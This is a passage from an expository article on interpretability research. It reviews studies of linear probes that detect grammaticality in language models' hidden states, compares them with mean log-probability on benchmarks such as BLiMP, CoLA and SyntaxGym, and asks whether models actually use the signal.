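*Decoding Probing* (2024) had already used models' activations to label sentences from minimal pairs as grammatical or ungrammatical. But a probe trained on a benchmark may learn quirks of that benchmark. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used the benchmarks only for testing and made their own training data by damaging ordinary text.

They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from books in Project Gutenberg, and assigned each sentence one kind of damage:

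- inserting one to five random words, as in "They had to Krenz do it";
- deleting one to five words, which turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his, Nelly?";
- shuffling five neighbouring words, as in "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come".

The researchers labeled the originals grammatical and the damaged versions ungrammatical. These labels are slightly unreliable, since deleting "old" from "The old snails died" leaves a grammatical sentence. To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged versions.

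Wang and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each layer of six base models, using 80% of the sentences, and kept the layer whose probe did best on the remaining 20%. The best layer was usually near the middle, such as layer 18 in Gemma-2-9B. They then tested the probes on the three English collections for which they had also measured mean log-probability. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and its last row shows the span of the intervals for mean log-probability across the same six models.

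| Probe on | BLiMP, AUC | BLiMP, correct pairs | CoLA, AUC | SyntaxGym, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73–0.74 | 84% | 0.78–0.80 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 84–85% | 0.81–0.82 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 | 86–87% | 0.79–0.81 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 88% | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75–0.76 | 85% | 0.78–0.80 | 0.60–0.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.71–0.72 | 80–81% | 0.74–0.76 | 0.55–0.60 |
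| Mean log-probability, all six | 0.58–0.62 | 75–80% | 0.62–0.70 | 0.49–0.56 |

The probes did better in every comparison, although the two intervals overlap for OLMo-3-7B on SyntaxGym. They are still far from perfect, and none had an AUC much above 0.8 on any of the three collections.

A probe also has its own cut-off of 0.5, so it can classify a single sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. With that cut-off, the probes classified sentences more accurately than the same models did when Wang and colleagues showed them a few examples and asked whether each sentence was acceptable. Some of the smaller models may have been unable to learn the task from a few examples.

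### Where the improvement comes from

A probe could have a higher AUC than log-probability because it detects errors better or because its scores depend less on the message. The results for particular kinds of error help tell these explanations apart. Each cell gives the lowest and highest values among the six models.

| Kind of error | Correct pairs, log-probability | Correct pairs, probe | AUC, log-probability | AUC, probe |
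|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun does not match its noun | 98–99% | 90–98% | 0.65–0.69 | 0.78–0.93 |
| Determiner does not match its noun | 91–93% | 90–99% | 0.63–0.67 | 0.81–0.97 |
| Verb does not match its subject | 79–88% | 88–97% | 0.60–0.64 | 0.76–0.86 |
| Question about a part of the sentence that does not allow one | 64–72% | 70–80% | 0.55–0.62 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Words wrongly left out of a repeated phrase | 82–89% | 71–78% | 0.59–0.63 | 0.63–0.69 |

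For reflexive pronouns, the probes ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly than log-probability did, so they were no better at detecting the error. Yet their AUC was much higher. Differences between sentences unrelated to the error must therefore have affected their scores less.

For determiners, the AUC for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.64 with probability to 0.97 with the probe. In the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.64 means the scores of correct sentences have a standard deviation about twice the penalty for an error. At 0.97, the standard deviation is about 0.4 times the penalty. The probe's score therefore lacks most of the variation that makes a probability threshold fail.

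### Other languages

Wang and colleagues also applied the probes to six other languages without further training. The table gives the AUCs for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the best results.

| Language | Mean log-probability | Probe trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

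Within the Dutch minimal pairs, log-probability was slightly more accurate than the probe, at 86% against 84%. It was less accurate only when the researchers pooled the sentences, as expected of a score that depends heavily on the message. For Chinese, however, the probe was more accurate even within pairs, at 75% against 62%.

The high figure for Swedish is less impressive than it looks. Nielsen (2023), in *ScandEval*, made the ungrammatical Swedish sentences by deleting one word or swapping two neighbouring words, which closely resembles the damage in the probe's training data. Nobody collected human judgments of these sentences.

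In Russian, log-probability had an AUC below 0.5 in all four of the models tested, from 0.44 to 0.47. This would happen if the ungrammatical sentences tended to have likelier messages than the grammatical ones. The makeup of the Russian collection, *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022), makes this possible but does not prove it. Some of the sentences come from linguistics publications, and nine translation and paraphrasing programs produced the rest. If the programs' faulty sentences were mostly about everyday matters, they could easily be more probable than a linguist's constructed examples. Some of the unacceptable sentences also contain errors of meaning or invented content, so the two groups differ in more than grammar.

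Transfer between languages was much weaker in smaller models. With Llama-3.2-1B, the English probe barely beat log-probability in Dutch (0.59 against 0.58) and only matched it in Japanese (0.57). Probes trained on one of the other six languages and tested on another had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60 in that model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English dominates the training text. The English probe also had the advantage of being trained on different and much more varied sentences.

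### Plausibility and probability

A pure test of grammar should do no better than chance at choosing between "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", since both are grammatical. On three collections of such pairs, the probes did substantially worse than log-probability at picking out the plausible sentence, but they did better than log-probability on grammar. A probe that was merely better at detecting anything unusual would have beaten log-probability on both tasks.

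The probes' scores also correlated only loosely with log-probability, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. Some correlation is inevitable, because a grammatical error lowers both. Giving the probes the sentence's mean log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve their results.

Wang and colleagues trained another linear probe to predict mean log-probability from the last token's hidden state, and it accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation. The hidden state therefore contains a good deal of information about how probable the sentence is, but a probe can detect grammaticality largely without using it.

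### Training a probe on misleading probabilities

Even with low correlations, a probe may rely partly on probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this by choosing training sentences for which probability was a misleading guide to grammaticality. They used mass-mean probes on the last token's state in the final layer of 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

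They fitted probes in three ways for each set of test sentences in BLiMP and a similar benchmark, SCaMP, using sentences from the other sets. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points and range from the worst-affected model to the one that gained most.

| Condition | Grammatical training sentences | Ungrammatical training sentences | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any | Any | |
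| Favour | Most probable 20% | Least probable 20% | −2.61 to +1.53 |
| Counter | Least probable 20% | Most probable 20% | −3.19 to +6.12 |

In the Counter condition, the training data resembled a set in which every grammatical sentence is improbable, like "The ancient crustaceans expired", and every ungrammatical one is more probable, like "Snails died the old". A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. It should do worse than chance on the test sentences, where the grammatical ones tend to be more probable.

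No model lost more than 3.19 points, and some gained. Except in the smallest models, the Counter probe succeeded on nearly all the test sets on which the baseline probe had succeeded. Making probability a reliable guide, as the Favour condition did, never raised accuracy by more than 1.53 points.

These losses are small, but mass-mean probes are not very accurate to begin with. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified an average of 66.6% of English sentences correctly, 16.6 points better than chance. A loss of 3.19 points would be about a fifth of that margin. Probability may therefore contribute a little to some models' probes, but it cannot be the main thing they detect.

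### Transfer between kinds of error

Li and Kim also asked whether a probe fitted to one kind of error can detect others. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. This standard is low, since a probe that is right 56% of the time could meet it.

The researchers first fitted probes to LI-Adger, the collection of linguists' examples, and tested them on BLiMP's 67 sets. The probes succeeded on anywhere from 13.4% of the sets, for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 94.0%, for Qwen3-14B. Classifying single sentences with the probes was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs. When the researchers used the probes to compare the two sentences in each pair, the results ranged from 13.4 points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, and larger models tended to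 do better.

Next, they fitted a probe to each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested it on all 40. Excluding cases where the training and test sentences involved the same area of grammar lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. For example, a probe fitted to determiner errors can often detect errors in reflexive pronouns. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher when the area of grammar matched, so part of what the probes detect is specific to the kind of error.

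The signal appears at the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical. In "These dogs likes to jump", probes fitted to "likes" detected it, while probes fitted to "dogs" found nothing. The sentences in a pair may already contain different words by that earlier point, so if the probes were picking up differences in wording, they should have succeeded there too.

The same direction does respond somewhat to things other than grammar. Li and Kim tested probes fitted to grammatical errors on sentences that differed in properties such as plausibility, truth or how easy they are to picture. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% for tests of grammar. To see whether this overlap explained their results, Li and Kim removed it. If φ is the direction that separates plausible from implausible sentences, for instance, the part of θ that does not lie along φ is

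θ − [(θ · φ) / |φ|²] φ

Probes that used only this remaining part detected grammatical errors about as well as before. When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction of other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the procedure can remove a signal that is present.

In two Llama models, probes fitted to English sentences succeeded on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese almost as often as probes fitted to each of those languages, but in Qwen3-4B and an OLMo model they succeeded far less often.

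### Grammar or disorder?

The probes that Wang and colleagues trained detect more than jumbled text, even though their ungrammatical training examples were all crudely damaged sentences. They also detected errors well in sentences like "The cats licked itself", where every word is in a normal place. They did much worse on forbidden questions and wrongly omitted words, where each stretch of a few words may look normal. Li and Kim avoid relying on crude damage by using linguists' examples, though their probes are less accurate.

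Either way, somebody has to supply labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers must decide in advance which property to look for and that a dataset only approximates that property. Labels from linguists' examples mostly record judgments of acceptability. Using damaged sentences avoids the need for judges, but it assumes that published text is grammatical and that random damage makes it ungrammatical.

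The need for training also makes the comparison with log-probability somewhat unfair. The logistic probes learned from as many as 80,000 labelled sentences, while log-probability used none. Some of the probes' success could therefore come from their own training rather than from information in the language model's internal states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving probes arbitrary labels that they can learn only by memorising. Linear probes do comparatively badly on such tasks, which is one reason to prefer them. Li and Kim's shuffled labels serve a similar purpose. Belinkov also recommends comparing a probe with one trained on simple word representations or on a model with random weights. For grammaticality, those comparisons would show how well a classifier can do without a trained language model.

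### Does the model use the signal?

A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but the model may never use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers erased a property, such as parts of speech, from a model's hidden states. Even when a probe could predict the property accurately, erasing it did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found a similar gap for sentence structure. They trained probes to recover which words depend on which in 32 models. The probes' accuracy on a model did not predict how many BLiMP pairs that model ranked correctly. Even on the crucial link alone, such as the one between a subject and its verb, the probe's success or failure matched the model's in just 40% to 60% of cases. The probes were trained to recover sentence structure, not grammaticality,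 so the result is a reason for caution about reading grammaticality from internal states but does not rule it out.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for the part of a model that lowers a sentence's probability when it contains an error. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a hidden state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In six models, they switched off the features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical sentences paired with them.

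If those features were error detectors, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones. Switching them off often made ungrammatical sentences more probable, but it rarely left grammatical ones unaffected. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences rose by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. No model met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria on more than two of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, and no feature was consistently shared across all 13.

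This is consistent with the results from probes, because a probe can combine thousands of numbers, while Hardy and Padó looked for a small set of features that respond only to errors. They suggest that the relevant features may be spread over several layers, or that the autoencoders may have merged them with other features. But their results leave it uncertain whether models use a separate signal for grammaticality when they calculate probabilities.

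A more direct experiment would add the probe's direction to a model's hidden states, or subtract it, and measure how the probabilities change. The choice of direction would matter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports experiments of this kind for truthfulness and sentiment, at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the direction that best detected the property was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. The directions that best changed behaviour lay closer to the difference between the two averages, which is the θ of a mass-mean probe. If models use that direction for grammar, subtracting it should narrow the gap in log-probability between "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", but not the gap between "a glass of cold water" and "a glass of cold laptops".
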